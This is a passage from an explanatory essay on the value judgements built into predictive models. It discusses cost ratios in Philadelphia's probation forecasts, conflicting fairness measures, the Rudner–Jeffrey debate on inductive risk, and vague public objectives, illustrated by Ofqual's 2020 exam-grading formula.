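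Seed also added up the costs, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 10. On the training data, the model's 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses cost 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614, while flagging nobody would have cost 3,220. The result was similar on the test data. By the officials' own ratio, the department would have done better without the model. The arithmetic seems right to me. There were about 13 false alarms for every correct flag, so flagging this group is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Seed did not propose flagging nobody, and suggested that a ratio of ten might be too low.

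Berk and colleagues describe a special unit for the people the model flagged. Geoffrey Barnes, who worked on that study, later reported that the department never used the murder models on incoming cases. From 2009, it instead used a tool with a broader target. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) defines "high risk" as a forecast of murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years.

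The department's leaders again began with a ratio of ten, but the resulting model flagged far more people than the roughly 15% of cases their staff could supervise as high risk. After several more attempts they settled on a ratio of about 2.6. In the data used to build the 2011 version, the model flagged 18,812 of 119,935 cases, with 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses.

The 2.6 is also a ratio of error counts (11,700 divided by 4,468), so Seed's objection applies to it. It reflects the department's staffing at least as much as its view of crime. Nothing in the account suggests that officials had come to think a missed robbery or murder was only a quarter as bad as they first said. With a fixed number of places, they could have ranked people by risk and flagged the top 15% without needing a ratio.

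Barnes told the National Institute of Justice, the federal agency that funded the work, that balancing the errors "is not the job of the team's statisticians", because an agency's leaders have to live with the consequences. Those consequences also affect people on probation and their neighbours.

A later experiment casts doubt on what officials had assumed about the consequences of both kinds of error. Between May 2010 and April 2011, Hyatt and Barnes randomly assigned 832 cases newly classified as high risk to intensive supervision or ordinary probation. New charges after a year did not differ significantly between the two groups, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations. But more of the intensive group spent time in jail (67.6%, compared with 55.3% of those on ordinary probation), and more absconded (27.3%, compared with 16.1%).

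If a flag makes jail more likely, a false alarm harms the person flagged as well as wasting an officer's time. The threshold formula also sets the cost of a correct flag to zero, which is reasonable only if flagging someone prevents the crime. In Elkan's general version, $c_{FN}$ becomes the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct flag. If supervision prevents no crime, that difference is zero or less, and no level of risk justifies flagging anyone.

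The trial does not rule out that supervision can work. All its participants were male, and its sample was too small to reliably detect a modest fall in rare crimes. The programme used weekly reporting, drug tests and zero tolerance for broken rules, not the therapy and job training that Berk and colleagues had hoped for. Forecasts may also help a department decide whom to supervise less. CrimeSolutions rates another Philadelphia experiment, which reduced supervision for people at low risk, as "Promising".

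### Adding fairness to the objective

Modellers can also make fairness between groups an explicit aim. If $L$ is the average loss and $U$ is some measure of unfairness, they can add a penalty or impose a constraint:

$$\min_f\ L(f)+\lambda\,U(f)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_f\ L(f)\ \text{ subject to }\ U(f)\le u$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much loss the modeller will accept to reduce unfairness, and $u$ sets how much unfairness is tolerable.

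*Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (Zink and Rose, 2019) applies both methods to the formulas that adjust payments to American health insurers. These formulas use squared loss and tend to underestimate the costs of people with mental health or substance use disorders, about a fifth of the population. If such patients cost $10,000 on average and the formula predicts $8,000, an insurer loses $2,000 on each. It can't openly turn them away, but it can make its plan less attractive to them by changing which drugs and doctors it covers.

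Zink and Rose tested several penalties and constraints in simulations and on a sample of 100,000 insured people. They report that group fairness can improve by up to 98% while overall fit falls by only 4%. Most people would accept that trade-off, but "fairness" here means paying insurers enough for one chosen group, and other groups may need attention too.

The earlier example, in which 90% of patients cost 10 and 10% cost 20, shows how the methods are related. Let $U$ be the amount by which the prediction falls short of the smaller group's cost.

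| Prediction | Shortfall for the smaller group ($U$) | Average squared error ($L$) | Penalty weight ($\lambda$) that gives this prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 13 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 8 |
| 20 | 0 | 90 | 18 |

Either a penalty weight of 8 or a maximum shortfall of 5 gives a prediction of 15. The maximum shortfall may be easier to discuss in public because it is in the same units as the payments.

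When the model's output leads to a yes-or-no decision, modellers can instead leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. Suppose the 1,000 people in the probation example are group A. Group B also has 1,000 people, but 400 have a risk of 5%, 300 a risk of 20% and 300 a risk of 60%. The risk estimates are accurate in both groups.

| | Group A, threshold 50% | Group B, threshold 50% | Group A, threshold 10% |
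|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| False alarms, as a share of people who commit no serious crime | 4.6% | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| Misses, as a share of people who commit one | 55.6% | 30.8% | 25.9% |

With a common threshold of 50%, people with equal risks get equal treatment. But among people who would commit no serious crime, those in group B are more than three times as likely to face a false alarm as those in group A. If the department lowers group A's threshold to 10%, it flags the same share of each group. But it then flags people in group A with a 20% risk and doesn't flag people in group B with the same risk, and the false alarm rates still differ.

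### Why fairness measures conflict

A cleverer choice of thresholds would not remove the problem. Let $b$ be the share of a group that has the outcome, $v$ the share of flags that are correct and $s$ the share of cases that the model catches. Counting up the errors gives

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot s$$

If flags are equally reliable in two groups and the model catches the same share of cases in each, then $v$ and $s$ are the same for both. If $b$ differs between the groups, their false alarm rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false alarms or catches nobody.

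Champion (2025) explains in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* that most statistical measures of fairness belong to one of three families, which respectively require calibration within each group, flagging an equal share of each group, and equal error rates across groups. If the outcome is more common in one group than another, a model that satisfies one of these requirements cannot satisfy either of the others, except in degenerate cases.

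Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what to do next. Some whom Champion cites hold that only error rates matter morally, and others that only calibration does. The case for equal error rates is that innocent people in one group should not be wrongly flagged more often than innocent people in another. The case for calibration is that a risk of 20% should mean the same thing for everyone. Others would choose a measure case by case, relax the requirements until they are compatible, or drop them and weigh the real costs and benefits instead. Satisfying a measure for one pair of groups can also hide unfairness within them. For example, a model might have equal error rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, but different error rates for Black women.

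Some evidence supports looking at consequences directly. When Anderson and colleagues compared two versions of the infection calculator, the shares of infections detected in two groups of children were closer with the later version, but the gap between the groups in expected patient outcomes did not change significantly. These results depend on a simplified model of treatment that values outcomes by what an insurer or patient might pay.

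### Choosing a point on the curve

Even after people agree on a measure of fairness, they have to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Champion uses the idea of a Pareto optimal solution, one that cannot improve on any aim without doing worse on another. In the table of payments, a prediction of 10 is not Pareto optimal, because 11 has a smaller error and a smaller shortfall. A prediction of 21 is not Pareto optimal either, because 20 has a smaller error and also has no shortfall. Calculation can rule out both, but every prediction from 11 to 20 is Pareto optimal, and choosing among them means deciding how much extra error for everyone a smaller shortfall for one group is worth.

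Some trade-off curves have a "knee", a point beyond which a small gain on one aim requires a large loss on another. Champion notes that a knee can be a good place to look when decision-makers have no clear preferences. But someone who cares enough about the smaller group could reasonably go past it. The payment example has no obvious knee. Reducing the shortfall from 9 to 8 adds 1 to the average squared error, the next reduction adds 3, and the one after that adds 5.

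Decision-makers can state their priorities before training, or ask to see the possible solutions first. Champion thinks the second approach gives useful information to people who can't state their preferences precisely. Philadelphia's officials were in roughly that position. They could name a ratio of ten, but did not know how many people it would flag until the researchers had built a model with it.

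## Can modellers leave the value judgements to whoever uses the predictions?

Philadelphia's officials supplied a ratio, and the researchers built a model around it. Modellers could try to avoid such value judgements by estimating each person's risk as accurately as they can and letting officials decide what to do about it. If this works, training a model is a technical job and the political choices come afterwards. Philosophers of science argued about the same division of labour in the 1950s, and much of their argument applies to predictive models.

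### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists cannot do their work without making ethical judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

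Rudner did not rely on the easier point that scientists use values when they choose which problem to study, because opponents could answer that this choice comes before science begins. Someone could similarly agree that choosing a model's target is a value judgement but deny that it is part of the modeller's job.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. No single verdict suits them both, because a standard strict enough for children is needlessly strict for monkeys. The laboratory should therefore report a probability and let each decide.

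Suppose a batch has a 0.1% chance of containing active virus. If the doctor thinks that using a bad batch is 10,000 times as bad as discarding a good one, then by the threshold formula in the previous section, the doctor should discard any batch with a risk above about 0.01%. If the vet thinks it is 100 times as bad, the vet's threshold is about 1%. The doctor therefore discards the batch and the vet uses it, although they agree on all the facts.

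Rudner anticipated this reply. To report a probability of 0.1%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1%, and accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection among the most serious difficulties for the view. Another difficulty was that the view bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

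Predictive models fit Jeffrey's picture better than textbooks do, since many of them produce a probability for every case. In the probation example, one model flagged 100, 300 or 1,000 people depending on the ratio of costs. But a practical version of Rudner's objection still applies, because somebody has to decide when a model's probabilities are accurate enough to use. An error of one percentage point hardly matters to a department that flags people above 50%, but it matters a good deal to doctors who test small children for an infection once the risk reaches 2%.

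### Judgements made before there is a probability

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of method and the description of data, using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, as examples. *Douglas on choices and values in science*, a set of reading notes, describes one study in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then prepared slides of their livers. Over fourteen years, three groups examined the slides for cancerous lesions and got different results because they had different standards for what counts as cancerous. A strict standard avoids false alarms but may miss real cancers, which makes dioxin look less dangerous.

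Reporting a probability does not solve this problem, because the probability depends on the labels. Suppose 10 slides out of 100 show clear cancer and another 20 are doubtful. A model trained with only the clear slides labelled as cancer will give an average risk of 10%, and one trained with the doubtful slides included will give 30%. Each can be perfectly calibrated to its own labels. A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to record "doubtful" as a separate category and let users decide how to count it. That is a good remedy where it is available, but most users of a model never see the slides or other cases behind its labels. If a fraud model was trained with every inaccurate benefit claim labelled as fraud, an official who receives its score can't tell whether a claim is dishonest or mistaken.

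A probability also depends on which facts the model uses. Jeffrey wrote of probabilities relative to the available evidence, but people choose what evidence is available to a model. Suppose 100 people on probation have the same age and criminal record, and 20 of them will reoffend. A model that uses only age and record gives all of them a risk of 20%. A model that also uses employment might give 10% to the 50 who have jobs and 30% to the 50 who don't. Both sets of predictions are calibrated. With a threshold of 25%, the department flags nobody if it uses the first model and all 50 unemployed people if it uses the second.

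Models with the same target and features may still give the same person different probabilities, as the two admissions models at the American university did.

The way a prediction is reported can also involve a value judgement. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion, partly by considering the form in which scientists must communicate their results to policymakers. A tool that reports only "low", "medium" or "high" risk has two thresholds, and whoever set them has already made part of the decision.

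### Putting fairness into the decision rule

Economists have worked out conditions under which the division of labour holds exactly, even for someone who cares a great deal about equality. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, summarise the result, and their *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020) proves it. They imagine a "social planner" who builds the model, has a fixed number of places to fill and wants to maximise

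$$\sum_{g,w}\psi_g\,\theta(g,w)\,t(g,w)\,P(g,w)$$

Here $\theta(g,w)$ is the average outcome of people in group *g* with features *w*, $P(g,w)$ is their share of the population, and $t(g,w)$ is the proportion of them the planner admits. The weight $\psi_g$ is how much the planner values good outcomes in group *g*.

The planner should multiply each person's predicted outcome by the weight for their group and admit people from the top of the list. This is the same as giving each group its own threshold. If a disadvantaged group has a weight of 1.25, and everyone else has a weight of 1 and a threshold of 60%, the disadvantaged group's threshold is 48%. A planner who weights the groups equally would use a single threshold. Both planners want the most accurate predictions they can get, so both train the same model. Rambachan and colleagues call this result "equity irrelevance".

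On this account, putting fairness into training by removing features or adding constraints is usually a mistake, because it may throw away information the planner could have used to pick the right people within the disadvantaged group.

The result also covers some flawed targets. In the earlier hospital example, doctors spent $2,000 per chronic illness on group A and $1,600 on group B. A planner who knows these figures can keep the cost model and divide each patient's predicted cost by the figure for their group to estimate how many chronic illnesses they have. Rambachan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the planner loses nothing by making this correction after training. The planner should ignore the cost records only if they seem to contain no information about illness.

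But the planner can't learn the $2,000 and the $1,600 from cost records. In the proof, these figures come from the planner's prior beliefs about how the recorded outcome relates to the one that matters, and the planner can't test those beliefs with more cost data. Two officials who disagree about how much care group B is missing will correct the same predictions differently. To make the same correction, they also have to agree that illness is the outcome that matters. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that many decisions have no precisely defined outcome of interest.

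The planner must also be free to use every feature, including group membership. Where the law forbids this, the planner can't set a threshold of 48% for one group and has to build equity into the ranking itself. Suppose 80% of applicants from school M belong to the disadvantaged group, compared with 20% from school N. The model predicts a 50% chance of success for applicants from M and 55% for those from N, whatever their group. If the planner knows only the school, the average weight is 1.2 for M and 1.05 for N. The weighted scores are 60 and about 58, so applicants from M now rank first. The planner can still train an accurate predictor, but the score that orders the applicants is no longer a probability, and someone who receives only that score can't separate the prediction from the planner's values.

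The planner often does not build the model. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that predicting cost may have suited hospitals and insurers but not society. In their model of regulation, some employers want to discriminate, and without disclosure the regulator can only ban features. Every extra feature allows better predictions but gives those employers another way to screen out the disadvantaged group. If employers have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can hold them all to the same rule and should let them use any feature that helps to predict the outcome.

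This second result rests on strong assumptions. The regulator must want the same thing as employers who don't discriminate, and Rambachan and colleagues set aside the gap between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. The result therefore offers little help against an unprejudiced hospital that prefers to predict cost.

### Technical standards that favour some people

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that values also enter when modellers seem to follow purely technical standards. Many rules fit the same past data, so modellers need a further reason to prefer one, such as simplicity. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that these standards take on the values of the society that applies them. One of Johnson's examples is the sleeping pill Ambien, which the American drug regulator approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty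 years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, leaving many of them unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity that treated male bodies as the standard case.

It seems fair to say that the single dose was just inaccurate and that better research corrected it, but average accuracy will not always expose such a mistake. In the earlier example, most patients cost 10 and a smaller group cost 20. Suppose the objective function adds a penalty of 2 for using a feature that distinguishes them. If the smaller group is 10% of patients, the feature reduces the average squared error from 9 to 0, so training keeps it. If the group is only 1%, the feature reduces the error by about 1, so training drops it, and the model underestimates the cost of everyone in that group by almost 10. Whoever set the penalty has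 in effect decided that these patients are too few to justify a more complicated model.

Johnson also considers how Jeffrey's reply would apply to COMPAS, the risk score for defendants. Its maker's guide describes five steps, from assessing a person to evaluating the results of a plan, and assigns the software to the first. A judge might use the same score to decide who gets bail or who gets help to avoid reoffending, so one could argue that weighing the risk of error is part of the judge's decision. Johnson answers that scores influence judges whatever the makers intend, and that most machine-learning programs classify people instead of only giving a probability.

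These answers only partly meet the objection. People do not always defer to a score, as the admissions officers at the American university showed, and officials can choose the threshold for a program that classifies people automatically. Johnson allows, for the sake of argument, that calculating probabilities from a fixed body of evidence might be free of values, but that would not cover most of what people do with machine learning.

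Laufer and colleagues point to other commitments that are easy to miss in an optimisation. An optimisation compares only the options someone has listed. A bail tool that offers only jail or release leaves out sending the defendant a reminder. The result also depends on whether an aim goes into the objective or into a constraint. A developer who maximises profit subject to a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will tend to build exactly that minimum.

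They also warn about dividing one decision into separate problems whose answers affect each other. For example, a transit authority might decide how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then set the toll, although the toll changes how many cars use the road. Predicting an outcome and then choosing how to respond divides a decision in the same way, and it can go wrong when the response changes the outcome.

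### Predicting what would happen under each option

Doctors can face this problem when they decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a case, based on a study from Pittsburgh, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. The prediction was accurate as long as doctors kept doing this. If they had relied on it to send patients with asthma home, more of these patients would probably have died.

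Let $r_0$ be a person's risk without help, $r_1$ the risk with help, and $d$ the share of similar people who got help in the past. Assuming that help went to similar people more or less at random, a standard model predicts

$$d\,r_1+(1-d)\,r_0$$

This figure reflects both the person's own prospects and past policy. In an invented example, three people have just lost their jobs, and the outcome to be predicted is long-term unemployment.

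| Worker | Risk without training | Risk with training | Similar workers who got training | Standard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| Q | 80% | 78% | 10% | 80% |
| R | 80% | 50% | 90% | 53% |

P and Q look almost the same in the last column, although training would help P a lot and Q hardly at all. P and R have identical prospects, but R looks much safer because people like R usually got training.

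Predictions of this kind can distort a debate about aims. Suppose some officials want to give training places to the workers at highest risk, while others want to avoid spending money on people whom training won't help. The first group may take a risk of 80% as a reason to act, and the second as a sign that nothing will work. Using Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found in earlier work that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective training, though they stood to gain the most from it. Giving them priority would narrow the gap between men and women in finding new work without raising long-term unemployment overall. Both groups could have supported that policy, but they could not have learned this from standard predictions.

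Zezulka and Genin also reject the idea that modellers should adjust predictions to avoid the most harmful errors. Overestimating a woman's risk could exclude her from training if officials reserve it for workers at moderate risk, while underestimating her risk could exclude her if they reserve it for workers at the highest risk. Modellers can't tell which error to guard against until officials have chosen a policy, and officials may need the predictions to choose one. Accurate predictions can also do harm. If officials refuse to train a worker because a prediction makes the case seem hopeless, their refusal may keep the worker unemployed and make the prediction come true.

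Their alternative is close to Jeffrey's. Modellers should predict the outcome under each available option, as accurately as possible, so that people with different values can argue from the same figures. This is a better division of labour than handing over a standard prediction, but it requires more evidence. Records show what happened to each worker under only one option. To estimate the other outcome, modellers usually have to assume that no unrecorded fact affected both who got training and who found work. If everyone like R had been trained, the records would contain no direct evidence about R's risk without training.

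Some decisions don't need this extra work. An ordinary forecast is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. When the extra work is needed, somebody still has to choose which options to compare and which outcome to predict. A programme that reduces long-term unemployment by pushing people into badly paid jobs will look successful if nobody predicts wages.

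### What can wait until after training

Users can set the threshold after training if they receive probabilities, and they can give groups different weights where the law allows it. Modellers can leave more choices open by reporting more than one number. For the five patients with identical features in the previous section, a modeller could report an 80% chance of costing 1 and a 20% chance of costing 16. Users could then choose whether to calculate the mean or the median, instead of the modeller choosing for them.

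Someone has to choose the target before a model can make predictions. A college that receives predictions of first-year grades can admit more or fewer applicants, but it can't turn those predictions into estimates of years in public service. Modellers could predict both outcomes and let the college decide how to weight them, though somebody would still have to choose which outcomes to include. The same is true of features. Modellers could supply one set of risk estimates that uses employment and another that doesn't, but an official who receives only one set usually can't work out the other.

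Officials can choose the target and the features before training, which is consistent with Jeffrey's argument. But modellers can't start work until someone has made these value judgements. If no official does, the modellers have to make them, as some of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees did.

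## Should a public body state its objective exactly?

A public body that wants to use a model may never have agreed on an objective, because laws and policies often come out of bargaining between people who want different things. *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (Coyle, 2020) gives the example of emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. A government could set criteria for these loans without deciding whether it mainly wanted to save jobs or get its money back.

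Suppose the criteria allow a loan to any firm that has fewer than 250 staff and has seen its sales halve. A hotel with 80 staff and a 60% chance of repaying qualifies, and so does a software firm with 10 staff and a 95% chance. Politicians who care most about jobs and politicians who care most about repayment can both vote for these criteria. But if the department wants a model to rank the applicants, somebody has to choose the model's target. The software firm comes first if the target is repayment, but the hotel probably does if it is jobs saved.

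### The case for stating it

Kleinberg and colleagues think having to choose an objective is an advantage. When a manager hires a salesperson, outsiders have to guess what the manager was looking for, and the manager may not know either. A company that trains a model to screen applicants has to specify the outcome it wants. If the law makes the company keep its records, outsiders can ask whether that outcome was a reasonable choice.

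A model can also quantify how much pursuing one aim sets back another. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an elite college where admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades, because applicants come from schools of unequal quality. The college can use a model to estimate how far grades would fall, and then has to say how large a fall it would accept.

Sometimes the data show that two goals conflict less than people feared. Coyle worries that a bail algorithm could reduce the jail population but deny bail to a higher proportion of minority defendants. In the New York simulation described earlier, the jail population and the Black and Hispanic share of it could both fall.

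Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, expect that government officials who have to explain their models will also have to be more explicit about their objectives, which may expose trade-offs that were previously hidden. They think there may have to be a public debate about how to weight those objectives. They add that technical explanations will often work only if people have reason to trust the organisation that uses the model.

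### The case for leaving it vague

In the essay with the loan example, published a few months later, Coyle pays more attention to what a government could lose by being explicit. Compromises work "by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". People who think prison is for punishment and people who think it is for rehabilitation can agree on sentencing guidelines, but they might not if they had to agree on the purpose of prison first.

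Coyle thinks this problem rarely arises where everyone wants the same thing, as when a bank and its customers both want to prevent fraud. Even then, they may disagree about the threshold for refusing a card, since the bank may not count the harm to honest customers whose cards it refuses.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of compromise an incompletely theorized agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in a legal dispute try to agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Sunstein sees this as a source of social stability and a way for people who disagree to show each other respect. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1996) extends the idea from law to democratic discussion.

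Sunstein also co-wrote the paper in which Kleinberg and colleagues welcome the specificity of algorithms. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because an objective can be a compromise. The politicians in the loan example might give jobs and repayment equal weight without either side accepting the other's reasons. But agreeing on an objective is riskier than agreeing on the result of a single case, because the objective will determine the outcome of thousands of cases that nobody has looked at yet.

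### How England calculated exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England, including A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which universities use to choose students. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, describes the method that replaced them in its technical report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

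The government seems to have publicly stated its aim of preventing grade inflation, although Coyle writes that it had not. According to Ofqual, the education secretary told Parliament in March that grades would follow a similar pattern to other years, and later that month directed Ofqual to keep to this as far as possible. Ofqual also consulted the public on five aims of its own: to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, apply a common method to all of them, avoid systematically favouring any group, finish on time and use a method that was easy to explain.

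Some of these goals conflict once anyone puts numbers on them. In Ofqual's sample figures for one subject, 36.1% of the pupils in the top tenth by earlier exam results got an A*, the highest grade, and 42.5% got an A. Even for this group, the most likely grade was an A. Giving every pupil their most likely grade based on earlier results alone would therefore have meant no A*s at all, which would not have been a normal distribution of grades.

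Ofqual asked teachers to give each pupil a grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. The grades were generous and would have put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Research suggested that teachers were better at ranking pupils than at predicting grades. Ofqual therefore used the rankings and ignored the teachers' grades in all but the smaller classes.

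The grades themselves came mostly from the school's past. For each grade *k*, the predicted share of a class getting that grade or better was

$$P_k=c_k+r\,(q_k-p_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of the school's pupils who got at least grade *k* in that subject from 2017 to 2019. The terms $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the predicted shares for this year's pupils and for the earlier ones, based on national data and the pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The number $r$ is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower. If this year's pupils did as well at GCSE as the earlier ones, $q_k$ equals $p_k$ and the class gets the school's earlier distribution of grades.

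The teachers' ranking then determined who got which grade. In a class of ten, the top pupil was placed 5% of the way down the class, the second 15%, and so on. Each pupil got the highest grade for which the predicted share of pupils at that grade or above was at least that percentage. The top pupil could therefore get an A* only if the formula predicted at least 5% A*s.

### A strong pupil in a class of ten

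Suppose a school enters ten pupils a year for a subject. Of its 30 entries from 2017 to 2019, 6 got a B, 10 a C, 9 a D, 4 an E, and 1 failed. This year the teachers have an exceptional pupil, whom they rank first and give an A*.

| Rank in class | Grade if the class has the same GCSE results as earlier ones | Grade if the top pupil's GCSE results are outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | B | B |
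| 3 | C | B |
| 4 and 5 | C | C |
| 6 | D | C |
| 7 and 8 | D | D |
| 9 and 10 | E | E |

In the middle column, the top pupil gets a B because nobody at the school has done better. For the last column, the top pupil moves from the fifth tenth of A-level pupils, ranked by GCSE results, to the top tenth. In Ofqual's sample figures, 0.5% of pupils in the fifth tenth got an A*, compared with 36.1% in the top tenth. Moving one pupil in ten therefore raises the predicted share of A*s by about 3.6 percentage points, still less than 5%. The pupils ranked third and sixth each go up a grade too, because the formula used GCSE results to predict grades for the whole class.

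A final national adjustment could move pupils close to a boundary. The rest of the calculation is simple enough to do by hand, but a pupil who understands every step may still object to it.

### Small classes

The formula was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight there. Ofqual measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entries and the earlier ones, which for the class of ten is 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/30) = 15. If the result was 15 or more, the formula alone determined the distribution of grades. If it was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. In between, Ofqual blended the two.

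A school that entered three pupils a year would have a figure of 4.5. The exceptional pupil would therefore keep the teachers' A* in a class of three, but get a B or an A in a class of ten.

Teachers' grades were generous, so subjects with many small classes did well. The share of grades at A or above was higher than Ofqual's national prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and 0.4 in maths.

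Coyle points out that the rule helped affluent private schools, where classes are often small. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives (state schools that don't select by ability) and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Independent schools gained more points than comprehensives partly because they started with a higher share, and both rises were about a tenth of the 2019 share. The colleges gained almost nothing even relative to their 2019 share, probably because they teach larger classes.

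### Which failures came from the aim?

Ofqual's process lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Some pupils missed the grades they needed for university, and after a few days of uproar the government abandoned the results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that pupils then received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. As a result, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were A or above, so the government had given up on keeping the distribution of grades steady.

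Many grades were lowered because the aim was to reproduce the 2019 distribution. The teachers' figures were above those for 2019 at every grade, and the gaps add up to about 52 grade steps for every 100 entries, where one step is a drop from, say, B to C. Any method that achieved the aim would have had to lower grades by that many steps. Ofqual's process lowered them by about 41, so it was more lenient than the aim required.

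The method determined which pupils lost out. Ofqual considered lowering every school's grades by the same amount. That would have been better for the exceptional pupil in the example, but pupils with cautious teachers would have received lower grades because other teachers had been generous. Ofqual also considered predicting each pupil's grade from that pupil's own GCSE results, but decided that these predicted individual grades too poorly and that using them this way would override the teachers' rankings.

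The education secretary had asked for a familiar distribution of grades and a standard approach across schools, and Ofqual treated the school-level formula as one of several ways to provide them. The ceiling on the top pupil's grade therefore looks more like a fault of the method than of the objective, although Ofqual chose that method so that a grade would mean the same whichever school a pupil attended, which is also a reasonable aim. Coyle, by contrast, describes the objective itself as no grade inflation "school by school", which conflicts almost by definition with fairness to individuals.

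Ofqual's test for comparing methods had a similar weakness. Ofqual tried eleven models on the 2019 results and judged them mainly by how often they got a pupil's grade exactly right. By that measure, a grade that is too low is no worse than one that is too high, although Ofqual wrote that giving many pupils too low a grade would have far more serious consequences. Exceptional pupils at weak schools have little effect on the score because there are so few of them. The test also ranked pupils by their real exam marks, so it probably overstated how accurate the method would be with teachers' rankings.

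Even the rounding rule affected pupils' grades. A class of ten with a predicted A* share of 3.6% should get about a third of an A*, and Ofqual's rule rounded this to zero. Rounding up would have given the top pupil an A*, but doing so everywhere would have produced too many A*s, so Ofqual would have had to take some away from other pupils.

### Who decides what a vague aim means?

The exam grades partly support Kleinberg and colleagues, because Ofqual published its formula and outsiders can therefore work out why a pupil got a B and argue about the reason. Some people objected before the results came out. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of released emails, includes a warning that basing grades on schools' past results would build in inequality and hurt improving schools. But Ofqual published its full account of the formula only in August, too late for a public debate about cases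 like the class of ten.

Publishing the aims did not produce agreement about the results. In the consultation, 89% of respondents supported the aims, but only 54% agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades, and 45% agreed that the model should ignore whether a school was improving. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. In Coyle's sentencing example, people with different aims agree on a practice, whereas respondents to the exam consultation broadly supported abstract aims without having seen what would happen to individual pupils.

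Ordinary years support Coyle's argument better. Exam boards normally use statistical predictions to help keep the distribution of grades steady. This conflicts little with fairness to individuals because pupils' own exam papers determine who does best, so nobody had to say which aim mattered more until there were no exams.

A common reply to Coyle is that a vague aim has to be made exact before a computer can act on it, so whoever writes the code picks a number, perhaps without telling anyone. Ofqual had to set limits for small classes and chose 5 and 15. It also simulated limits of 10 and 20, which would have let more pupils keep their teachers' grades. It estimated that those limits would raise the share of grades at A or above by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the limits it chose. Ofqual published these figures, but a less open agency could have written the limits into the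 code without disclosing them.

This is a good reply to an agency that has already decided to use a model, but it is less convincing as a reason to use one. People can also apply a vague aim and adjust their view of it as they meet new cases, though they may all adjust it differently. When Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, many interpreted the instruction for themselves and gave the grade the pupil would get on a good day, some more generously than others.

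If a public body uses a model, it should probably state the objective exactly and show people what that objective would do in particular cases before asking them to agree to it. Few parents could say how much weight a formula should give to a school's past results, but most could say whether the best pupil in a class of ten should get a B because nobody at the school has done better. They could agree on the answer for different reasons, as Sunstein's litigants do.

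## On what grounds are features ruled out?

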